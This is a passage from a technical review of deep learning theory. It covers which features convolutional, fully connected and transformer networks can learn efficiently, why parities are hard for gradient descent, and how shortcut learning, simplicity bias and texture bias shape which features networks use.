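The evidence from real images is encouraging but less clear. In their first paper, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and those with a larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate. However, the networks' units did not learn individual digits, so the proof does not explain the improvement. A larger p also helped on photographs of objects, but there the researchers trained only a small classifier on features from a pre-trained ResNet.

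Changing the labels can have the same effect as changing the activation function. Li and colleagues proved that a similar two-layer ReLU network learns the separate centres if every training example is labelled with its subclass. A non-robust network could also fit these finer labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent reaches the robust one. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on all ten classes and another on only two groups of five. The network trained on ten classes was more robust when both classified images by group.

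## Which features can only some architectures learn efficiently?

Architectures differ not only in their implicit biases but also in how much data and computation they need to find any solution that works on new data. Saying that an architecture "cannot learn" a feature can mean that no setting of its weights computes the feature, that it needs far more training examples than another architecture does, or that a modest number of examples contains enough information but training would take an impractical amount of computation to extract it. Researchers have proved results of all three kinds, mostly for artificial data.

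### Features that a network cannot compute

Proofs that a network cannot compute something usually concern very restricted networks. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) studies transformers with one attention layer. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words, bits or image patches. An attention head gives every token a positive weight and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The paper proves that a layer with k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits, however large the rest of the network is. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A layer with k + 1 heads can compute it.

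The smallest case is easy to check by hand. With one head, the answer depends on the sign of a sum s to which each bit makes its own separate contribution. For two bits, this means that

s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

Parity requires both terms on the left to be positive and neither term on the right to be, which is impossible.

One more head removes the obstacle, and practical transformers have many heads in many layers. A wide enough fully connected network can copy any convolutional network by setting the unneeded connections to zero and repeating the filter's weights at every position. So if a convolutional network learns a feature that a wide fully connected network misses, the cause must be training rather than a limit on what the fully connected network can represent.

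### Learning every rotation at once

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that convolutional networks can need far fewer examples than fully connected networks. The proof relies on a symmetry of fully connected networks.

Let the first layer of such a network multiply the input x by a matrix of weights A. Suppose a second network trains on the same data after someone has rotated every input, which means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix U that preserves lengths and angles. If the second network's first layer starts at AUᵀ, then

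(AUᵀ)(Ux) = Ax

because UᵀU is the identity matrix. From there on, both networks compute the same thing. The gradient for the first layer is an error signal multiplied by the transposed input, so if a training step changes the first network's weights by Δ, it changes the second network's by ΔUᵀ. The new weights are A + Δ and (A + Δ)Uᵀ, and the same relation holds again at the next step. The two networks therefore give the same answers on corresponding inputs throughout training.

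In practice, the second network would start from its own random weights. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, AUᵀ has the same distribution as A, so the network learns the rotated data exactly as well as the original when averaged over random starting weights. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is one such rotation, so a fully connected network learns scrambled photographs as well as normal ones. The symmetry also explains why the fully connected networks in the planted-pattern experiments did equally well in every direction.

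For example, suppose each input has d coordinates, all zero except one, which equals the label, +1 or −1. A method with the rotation symmetry can only use the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If it is trained on fewer than d/2 examples, a new input is perpendicular to all of them at least half of the time. The inner products are then all zero and the method can do no better than chance, so its overall error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network that multiplies every coordinate by one shared weight and adds up the results needs only one training example.

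In the main theorem, the input is 2d independent Gaussian numbers, split into halves u and v. The label is +1 if u has the larger energy (sum of squares) and −1 otherwise. For any d by d orthogonal matrix R, one can rotate the input so that the new halves are (u + Rv)/√2 and (u − Rv)/√2. The first half's energy minus the second's is then 2⟨u, Rv⟩, so each R gives a different version of the task.

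Choosing R means choosing d(d − 1)/2 independent angles. Li and colleagues show that the number of clearly different versions of R grows exponentially with the number of angles. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so only the labels contain information about which version is right, and each label provides at most one bit. Picking out one version among N takes about log₂ N labels, which here is of order d².

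Although an experimenter wants the network to learn only one of these versions, it does equally well on all of them, so it needs at least as many examples as a method that must handle any of them. A suitable two-layer convolutional network squares each number and adds the squares within each half. It then has to learn only how to weigh the two totals, and the number of examples it needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on d.

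For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers, R has about 1.2 million angles, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so this only indicates the scale. A related theorem has no hidden constant. The target is a sum Σ αᵢxᵢ² with unknown αᵢ, and the network has to reduce its squared error to a fraction ε of the average squared target. With d inputs, a fully connected network needs at least

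(1 − ε) · d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, and a convolutional one needs at most d. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is about 4.25 million examples against 3,072.

The energy feature is also non-robust in the 2019 sense. After rescaling to unit variance, the difference in energies has a usefulness of about 0.8. An attacker can lower this by about 1.4ε with a perturbation of total length ε that shrinks one half of the input and enlarges the other. A perturbation of length 0.6 therefore makes the usefulness negative, while a typical input of 3,072 Gaussian numbers has a length of about 55. The energy difference is thus a provable case of a useful non-robust feature that one architecture learns from few examples and another only from a great many. This comes close to what Engstrom and colleagues suggested in 2019, although the inputs are pure noise and the convolutional network has the right squares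 and sums built in.

The lower bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width trained by stochastic gradient descent, including with momentum, any learning-rate schedule and a penalty on squared weights, as long as the first layer starts from Gaussian weights. It does not cover Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. That scaling depends on the coordinate axes, so Adam keeps only the symmetry under shuffling. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a weaker gap on a different task, telling whether two white pixels on a black line are adjacent or have one pixel between them. On a line of d pixels, any method with the shuffling symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to get below 25% error, while the number a convolutional network needs does not grow with d.

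They also tried an energy task on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the label depended on whether the red or green channel had more energy. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones, as they did on Gaussian noise. The counting argument does not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and a learner could detect many rotations from the images alone. The evidence for real images therefore comes from the experiment rather than the theorem, and that experiment used an artificial label.

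### Locality or weight sharing?

A convolutional network's advantage could come from its small patches (locality) or from its shared filter weights. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by adding a locally connected network to the comparison, which has small patches but doesn't share weights.

They objected that the energy task is unlike vision because its label depends on a comparison between two halves of the input, not on a local pattern that can move around. In their task, an image consists of k patches of d pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Gaussian noise with variance σ² covers the whole image. All three networks have one hidden layer of k units and an activation function that sets small values to zero, which helps filter out the patches without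 a pattern.

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor of σ² that all the bounds share. The last column is for a 32 by 32 greyscale image cut into 16 patches, and only the ratios between its numbers are meaningful.

| Network | Examples needed | With k = 16 and d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 16,384 |
| Locally connected | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 1,024 to 1,280 |
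| Convolutional | at most k + d | 80 |

Any given patch contains the pattern in only one image out of k. A fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each position, and learning it at one position hardly helps at the others. Because of the rotation symmetry, the network also has no built-in information about which pixels belong together, so for each position it has to estimate a vector with kd entries. That takes about kd examples per position, or k²d in all. A locally connected network has the patches built in, so it estimates only d numbers per position. A convolutional network uses every image to estimate one shared pattern. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra k in the convolutional network's bound comes from their analysis of gradient descent and not from the task.

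The lower bounds apply to any training method with the matching symmetry, and the upper bounds apply to a version of gradient descent with two large steps. The task resembles photographs more than Gaussian energies do, but each image contains a single pattern that exactly fills one patch, and the background has no structure.

### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

Sometimes a small dataset is enough to determine a feature, but gradient descent still cannot find it. The standard example is the parity of k unknown bits among n. If each bit is +1 or −1, the label is the product of those k bits.

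When all inputs are equally likely, no single bit correlates with the label. Even someone who knows k − 1 of the relevant bits can only guess the label, because the last bit flips it half of the time. The parities of two different sets of bits are also uncorrelated. If you multiply them, the shared bits cancel, and the product is the parity of the remaining bits, which is +1 and −1 equally often.

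The network's gradient depends on the label through averages of the form

average of y · g(x)

where the current weights determine the function g. Each such average measures how well g correlates with the true parity. Since the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g², which we can take to be 1. A function g can therefore correlate strongly with only a few parities.

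If 10 of 100 bits are relevant, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of relevant bits. The squared correlation with a typical set is at most one part in 1.7 × 10¹³, so the correlation is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The gradient for the true set is almost the same as the gradient for any other set. A learner would need on the order of 10¹³ examples to distinguish this correlation from chance.

Yet 44 binary labels are enough in principle to pick out one set, because they can distinguish 2⁴⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹³, possibilities. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), the number of examples needed grows only as k log n. But for methods that tolerate some wrong labels, researchers believe that the computation needed grows as n to a power proportional to k, which is not much better than trying every set.

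When all labels are correct, parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every method. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the standard alternative, which does not use gradients. Each labelled example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, whose unknowns represent whether each bit matters. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, then solves the system quickly.

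### When the relevant bits are neighbours

An architecture can make a parity easier to learn by ruling out most of the possible sets of bits in advance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, study labels that depend on k consecutive bits in an n-bit input, where k is about log n. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, the consecutive bits can be in only 1,015 positions, whereas there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose any 10 bits.

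A fully connected network cannot take advantage of this. If the distribution of its starting weights does not depend on the order of the inputs, training it on the original bits is equivalent to training it on shuffled bits, and after shuffling, the relevant bits could be anywhere. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the network's initial gradient is tiny when the target is a parity of consecutive bits. In the example above, with a million hidden units, the gradient for the output weights has a typical length of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ (if no unit's activation exceeds 1).

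A convolutional network with filters of width k can learn the label by building a lookup table. When k is 10, there are only 1,024 possible patterns. With tens of thousands of random filters, each pattern will have some filter at every position that responds only to it. The output layer then has to learn only which responses at which position go with which label, which is an easy linear problem. The argument holds for any function of the k consecutive bits and any distribution of inputs. It doesn't depend on weight sharing, so a locally connected network would work as well.

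The proof for the fully connected network covers only the start of training. Lahoti and colleagues point out that it shows the gradient is too small for a computer with finite precision to use, but does not set a lower limit on the number of examples the network needs. The proof for the convolutional network also differs a little from practice, because the network's filters hardly change from their random starting values.

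The experiments are more convincing. The inputs were rows of handwritten digits, and the label was the parity of the middle three. Convolutional and locally connected networks, with filters wide enough for three digits, did well on rows of every length. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew and was no better than chance with 19 digits. The researchers then made the label depend on the first, middle and last digits. The fully connected network was much better than the other two on short rows, but all three did poorly on long ones. Limiting a network's filters to neighbouring inputs helps it find a local feature but makes it harder to find one that is spread out.

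### Sensitive functions in transformers

Transformers have trouble with a different kind of parity, where every bit of a long input matters. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, describe this using average sensitivity, the average number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Full parity has an average sensitivity of n for an input of n bits. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows like √n, and that of a function that returns only the first bit is 1.

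Transformers can compute full parity, but only in a fragile way. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one of them from −1 to +1 changes the average by only 0.002, and the network has to turn this small change into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their spread, can amplify the change enough if the spread is very small. But a slight change to the weights usually increases the spread, which removes the amplification.

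Hahn and Rofin prove this for inputs whose length goes to infinity, in networks that are much wider than they are deep. They add a tiny random change to all the weights (except the position codes) and measure the average squared change in the output. For a network whose outputs are always +1 or −1, the limit is at least

(average sensitivity) / n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the change that would result if the network returned 0 for every input. For the majority vote, the bound is zero in the limit. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs is therefore at an isolated point in weight space, surrounded by much worse networks.

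In experiments with up to 30 bits, this fragility grew steadily with length for parity, and was orders of magnitude smaller for less sensitive functions. Some transformers learned parity at these lengths. The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path gradient descent takes through it. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the theorem's restriction to very long inputs and to transformers in which every token can attend to every other.

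They also trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a random function of 10 bits. On the remaining inputs, the transformers' answers formed a less sensitive function than the true one. The transformers had learned a smoother feature that also fit the training examples, instead of the feature in the data.

The difficulty is specific to the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read the input one token at a time and update an internal state, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer inputs than they trained on, because they only need to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A transformer can do the same if it writes out the running parity after each bit, since each step then depends on just two values. With this change, the fragility stayed low even at lengths of around 300. Transformers also learn parities of k bits well when k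 is small, because the average sensitivity of such a function is k, however long the input is.

### Attention as a way to select bits

Attention can be an advantage for learning parities of a few bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) originally stated, in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, that a transformer with k heads can learn a parity of k bits with a number of trained weights proportional to k. The current version, retitled *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, proves a narrower result for parities of two bits out of d input bits.

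The network has two attention heads, each with a query vector of m numbers. Each position has a random code of the same length, and the closer the code matches a head's query, the more weight that head puts on the bit there. Training changes only the two query vectors. On average, the first gradient pulls both queries towards the codes of the two relevant positions, and much less towards any other code. The proof uses a very large learning rate, and softmax, the function that turns matches into weights, is exponential, so one step puts nearly all the attention on the relevant bits. At the start, each head puts slightly more weight on a different relevant bit, and the same step amplifies this difference until each head attends mostly to its own bit.

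A code length of about (log d)⁴ is enough. A fully connected network needs at least d weights, because any bit might matter and a bit without a connection cannot affect the output. Taken literally, (log d)⁴ is smaller than d only above roughly 5,500 bits. In experiments with 4 to 512 bits, the necessary code length grew at about the predicted rate, but with a smaller constant. With a linear function or an error function in place of softmax, more than half of the runs failed to converge at an ordinary learning rate.

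This gap is in the number of trained weights, not the amount of data. The proof requires about d⁴ examples, while earlier work showed that fully connected networks need only about d² for one-step training or roughly d for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Han and Ghoshdastidar think their bound is loose, since their transformers needed far fewer examples in practice. The comparison also favours the transformer in two ways. Its output is the product of the two heads' results, which equals the parity of two bits once each head has found one, so training only has to locate the bits. The weight count also leaves out the position codes, one for every bit.

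### Universality and its price

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a theorem that seems to remove all these limits. It shows that gradient descent on a suitable network can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. "Efficient" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The network has polynomial size, trains for a polynomial number of steps, and almost matches the accuracy of the original algorithm. The result also holds with a small amount of noise in the gradients.

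The network starts from weights chosen in advance so that its gradient updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm. These weights do not depend on the function it must learn, but they are far from random. This is compatible with the rotation argument, which requires Gaussian starting weights.

Training must also use one example at a time. With large batches and some noise in the gradients, Abbe and Sandon prove that the error rate on new data is at least

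½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of examples in a batch, and J adds up how strongly the network's weights would react to random labels during training. CP is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from those the network might have to learn. For parities of 10 bits among 100, CP is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. If J/σ is 100 and the batches are extremely large, the best possible accuracy is about 55%, whatever the architecture and starting weights. With m = 1, the second term is too large for the bound to rule anything out, so the bound is consistent with the universality result.

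If an "architecture" can include any choice of starting weights, gradient descent can learn any efficiently learnable feature with some architecture. The separations between architectures concern networks that start with ordinary random weights. Abbe and Sandon see little practical reason to train their constructed network instead of running the algorithm it imitates. They conclude that proving a limit on deep learning requires restricting something besides network size and training time.

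An earlier experiment shows how much the initial weights can matter within a single architecture. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) set the weights of a deep network by hand so that it computed parity exactly, then added random noise to the weights and trained the network. Its error returned to zero when the noise was small, but with more noise it never recovered the solution, even though the architecture could represent it.

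### Do image features meet these assumptions?

The hardness of parity depends heavily on uniformly random inputs. Suppose instead that each bit is independently +1 with probability 0.9, so that its average is 0.8. With k relevant bits, the covariance between the label and a relevant bit is then

0.8^(k − 1) − 0.8^(k + 1)

and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. For k = 10 this comes to about 0.05, which begins to stand out from chance after several hundred examples instead of 10¹³. Pixels in photographs are neither balanced nor independent, so a label that depends on many of them jointly will usually leave some trace in simpler statistics that gradient descent can follow.

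The known non-robust features also look unlike parities. Many of them, such as the planted stripes and the linear features in Goh's experiments, are weighted sums of pixels. Each pixel correlates slightly with the label, so even the first gradient points in a useful direction. Their average sensitivity is also low (1/n for the plain average of n bits), so Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives no reason to expect a transformer to miss them. These features can still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which change thousands of pixels slightly in a coordinated way, because average sensitivity only measures the effect of one complete flip at a time.

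Photographs satisfy the locality assumption better than the others, since edges, textures and small objects occupy small areas and can appear in many places. The results on locality and weight sharing therefore plausibly explain why a convolutional network would learn some image features from fewer examples than a fully connected one. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also found that convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10 at every number of weights they tried, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

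But these proofs compare whole families of architectures. They don't show a difference between two convolutional networks, such as a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, and all five networks in the 2019 transfer test were convolutional. They also don't compare convolutional networks with vision transformers on images, which would be the most relevant comparison today. A difference in how many examples two networks need also stops mattering once the training set is large enough for both, so a fully connected network that misses a feature when trained on 50,000 images may learn it from a billion.

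Parities are still useful for experiments, because a researcher can set exactly how hard each one is to learn and how reliably it predicts the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses noisy parities to compare fully connected networks with transformers.

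## When several features predict the label, which does each architecture use?

How reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily a network learns it are separate properties, and they can conflict. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them predictivity and availability. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

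P( y = sign(f(x)) )

A feature's availability is whatever makes a model more likely to use it than its statistics alone would justify. Availability has no single formula, because it depends on the learner as well as the data. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ has a predictivity of 1 and x₁ only 0.9. But x₁ is more available, because the raw x₂ is so small that gradient descent with the simple loss relies almost entirely on x₁.

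A shortcut is a feature that works on the training data but is not the one the designers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions networks that detect grass instead of cows, or a metal token instead of pneumonia.

### Size against reliability

Hermann and colleagues built inputs of 100 numbers by adding two random patterns, one per feature. The "core" feature had a predictivity of 0.9. The "shortcut" feature had the same predictivity or lower, but its pattern was larger, in some datasets 64 times as large. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's reliance on the two features with that of a statistically optimal classifier, which is unaffected by the size of the patterns.

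When both features were equally predictive, ReLU networks relied more on the larger one. When the size difference was large enough, they relied more on the larger feature even if it was less predictive, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Purely linear networks stayed close to the optimum. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias, so architecture changed which feature the network used on the same data.

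According to a neural tangent kernel calculation, wide two-layer ReLU networks rely more on whichever feature has the larger a · μ, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so a network would rely more on the less predictive feature once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The calculation assumes that the classes barely overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

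Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no such bias, but this follows almost automatically from how they measure bias. Their measure tracks how the shape of the learned function changes when a feature is rescaled, and the linear kernel has only one possible shape. A linear classifier can still favour a large feature if training is short or uses the simple loss, as in the two-coordinate example.

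In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network favoured the larger object, even when it was less predictive. They saw a similar effect on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing parts of the background or its colour raised accuracy again.

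Researchers can set predictivity and availability separately when they build a dataset, but it is harder to measure them separately in a trained network. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when its correlation with the label rose.

### How an easy feature blocks a better one

With the logistic loss, each training example pulls on the weights with a strength of

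1 / (1 + eᵐ)

where m is the label times the network's output. At the start of training, m is about 0 and the strength is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 5, the strength is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. If the easy feature does this for every example, there is hardly any gradient left to train a second feature, however good it is. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features starve rarer ones.

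*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual kinds of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves, for very wide networks and two interacting features, that increasing the strength of the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

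Its remedy is to penalise large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps m small, so the examples continue to affect the weights. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary. The architecture and data had not changed, so in this case the loss determined which features the network used.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple features. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions, and it usually helps networks generalise. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. Each input had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every example. A single threshold separated the classes in one coordinate, while the classes alternated in five bands, or "slabs", in each of the other 49.

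Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples to find out which coordinates a network used. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slabs at once had no effect. A fully connected network ignored the slabs even when there were 249. When the simple coordinate was removed from the training data, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

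The networks could rely on the simple feature even when it predicted the label less accurately. When a simple coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy and seven-band slabs each allowed 100%, fully connected networks scored between 94% and 95% on new data. Gradient starvation cannot fully explain this, because the examples that the simple feature gets wrong still produce gradients that update the weights. But the networks matched at least 98% of the training labels, so they must have fitted most of those examples without learning the slabs, presumably through memorisation.

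These preferences hardly differed between architectures. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simple coordinate, and nearly the same perturbation fooled all three. Four convolutional networks were trained on images of a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

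In these datasets, though, one feature is far simpler than the rest, which could hide smaller differences between architectures. By Shah and colleagues' measure, all the striped patterns in the earlier noise experiments are equally simple, because a flat boundary separates the classes in each. ResNet-18 still learned some patterns much more easily than others, and whether it relied on a signal planted in CIFAR-10 depended on the signal's direction. A definition of simplicity that ignores the architecture cannot explain those results.

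### Transformers and fully connected networks on noisy parities

Paren found clearer differences between architectures by making every feature a noisy parity. Each feature has its own block of d bits, and a hidden half of them determines the parity. Early gradients carry almost no information about which bits matter, so a feature with more bits is less available. There are 924 ways to choose half of 12 bits and 705,432 ways to choose half of 22. To lower a feature's predictivity, Paren flips one of the relevant bits in a fixed share of the examples, so that their parity gives the wrong label.

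The fully connected network has three layers. The transformer has three blocks and treats each bit as a token. Paren trained both for either a fixed 10,000 steps or 1.25 steps per training example. With the second budget, training uses each example about 320 times, whatever the size of the dataset.

On a single noiseless parity with the fixed budget, the fully connected network reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but got worse as the dataset grew. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score 50%.

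| Training examples | 18 bits, fixed budget | 18 bits, scaled budget | 22 bits, scaled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% | 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 240,000 | not tested | 100% | 70.2% |

The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance.

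The low scores in the first column have two causes. With 2,400 examples, the transformer matched 99.3% of the training labels but had memorised them. With 80,000, it matched only 50.6%, so it had hardly started to learn. When Paren generated new examples at every step, the transformer failed on parities of 12 bits. Greater variety in the data made training slower. It helped to train on a tenth of the 80,000 examples for the first 90% of the steps, then on all of them.

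The larger training budget removed much, but not all, of the problem. With 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the transformer learned 18 bits and averaged 70.4% on 20 bits. The fully connected network had learned 22 bits from the same number of examples in 10,000 steps.

The ranking reversed for noisy features, those with predictivity below 1. On these, the fully connected network often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer tended to learn the parity itself. With more data, the transformer became better at learning noisy features but gained little on large ones, while the fully connected network kept improving on large, reliable features.

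These experiments used one feature at a time. The architectures differed much less when two features competed directly. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85. The other had 6 to 12 bits, and Paren varied its predictivity. With 80,000 examples or more, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case. In this test, the transformer had the scaled budget and the fully connected network had the fixed one.

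The gap widened again with more features. In one dataset, five easy features each had a predictivity of 0.6, and a sixth feature, with up to 14 bits, always predicted the label correctly. A majority vote of the five easy features is right about 68% of the time, so a network must use the sixth to do much better. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data but failed to use the sixth feature when it had 10 bits or more, unless the easy features had only 2 bits each. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected network improved throughout, while the transformer often got worse.

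Another dataset had five features, ranging from one with 4 bits and a predictivity of 0.6 to one with 12 bits and a predictivity of 1. A tenth of the examples could be classified only with the 12-bit feature. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did best, at close to 78% accuracy. On larger datasets the fully connected networks did better, and the transformers never fully fitted the training data.

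Architecture may not explain all of this. At the same width setting, the transformer has about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network. It also had a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0003, and only the transformer had weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping. The extra parameters probably don't explain its trouble with large parities, since a fully connected network with about 2,000 parameters learned 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8. The learning rate doesn't seem to explain it either, because the transformer still got worse with more data when Paren raised its rate to 0.0003. Regularisation is a more serious confound for the results on noise, because dropout and weight decay both discourage memorisation. Comparing the two architectures with the same regularisation would help settle this.

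### When noise favours a simpler function

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) had already found that transformers resist noise better than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They flipped each input bit independently with some probability during training, left the labels correct, and tested on clean inputs. When the label was the majority vote of 3 or 5 hidden bits among 20 to 50, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of 4 bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did.

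For parities, this noise has the same effect as Paren's. If each of k relevant bits flips with probability p, the predictivity of the parity is

½ · (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ)

With k = 4 and p = 0.1, that is about 0.70. In both studies, therefore, transformers are comparatively good at learning noisy parities, though each study compares them with a different alternative.

But parities are a favourable case, because the formula stays above one half for any p below one half, so the parity of the noisy bits remains the best guess. Most functions lack this property. Suppose the label is 1 only if two bits are both 1, and p = 0.3. Even when both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both original bits were 1 is only 0.7², or 49%. The best strategy on the noisy data is therefore to always answer 0, which a network can learn perfectly without learning anything about the true rule.

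Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 hidden bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed on clean data. Across the sampled functions, the best rule for noisy inputs was usually less sensitive to single bit flips than the true rule, and never more sensitive.

The transformers might have failed only because the simpler rule was also more accurate on the training distribution. To rule this out, Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers still learned the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorised the training examples and learned neither rule. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within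 a narrow range.

The two architectures respond differently to the same data. Transformers' bias toward low sensitivity explains both their success on noisy parities and their failure on other functions. These results also limit how far Paren's findings on noise extend, since every feature in those datasets was a parity. Both studies used only random bits as inputs, and Peters and colleagues note that the effect needs more noise than natural datasets may contain.

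### Learning the activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the activation function that suits each dataset instead of comparing fixed architectures. They described the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

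On four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions gave little or no improvement over the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it produced a smooth curve very similar to the widely used GELU. When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity (7 for a picture of a seven, for instance), learned functions clearly helped, and the better networks computed less smooth functions. Learned functions also made neural networks perform as well as decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and made networks learn modular addition about ten times faster.

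Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not every task. They suggest that the fit with images arose because researchers developed standard designs largely by trial and error on images. Their evidence comes from small fully connected networks and easy datasets, so it does not show that the ReLU is the best choice for large image models.

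Two networks can be equally accurate but use different features. When the search started from zero instead of a ReLU, it found wave-like functions that classified images just as well. Teney and colleagues did not examine whether networks with these functions relied on different properties of the images.

One experiment used collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in which both parts predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimised for photographs, the same network relied more on the photographs for a while, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The activation function can therefore change which feature a network relies on, but the researchers had to decide in advance which part they wanted it to use.

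### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known dispute about feature preferences concerns ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

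Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to classify by shape, but it usually doesn't, because texture predicts the ImageNet labels well enough.

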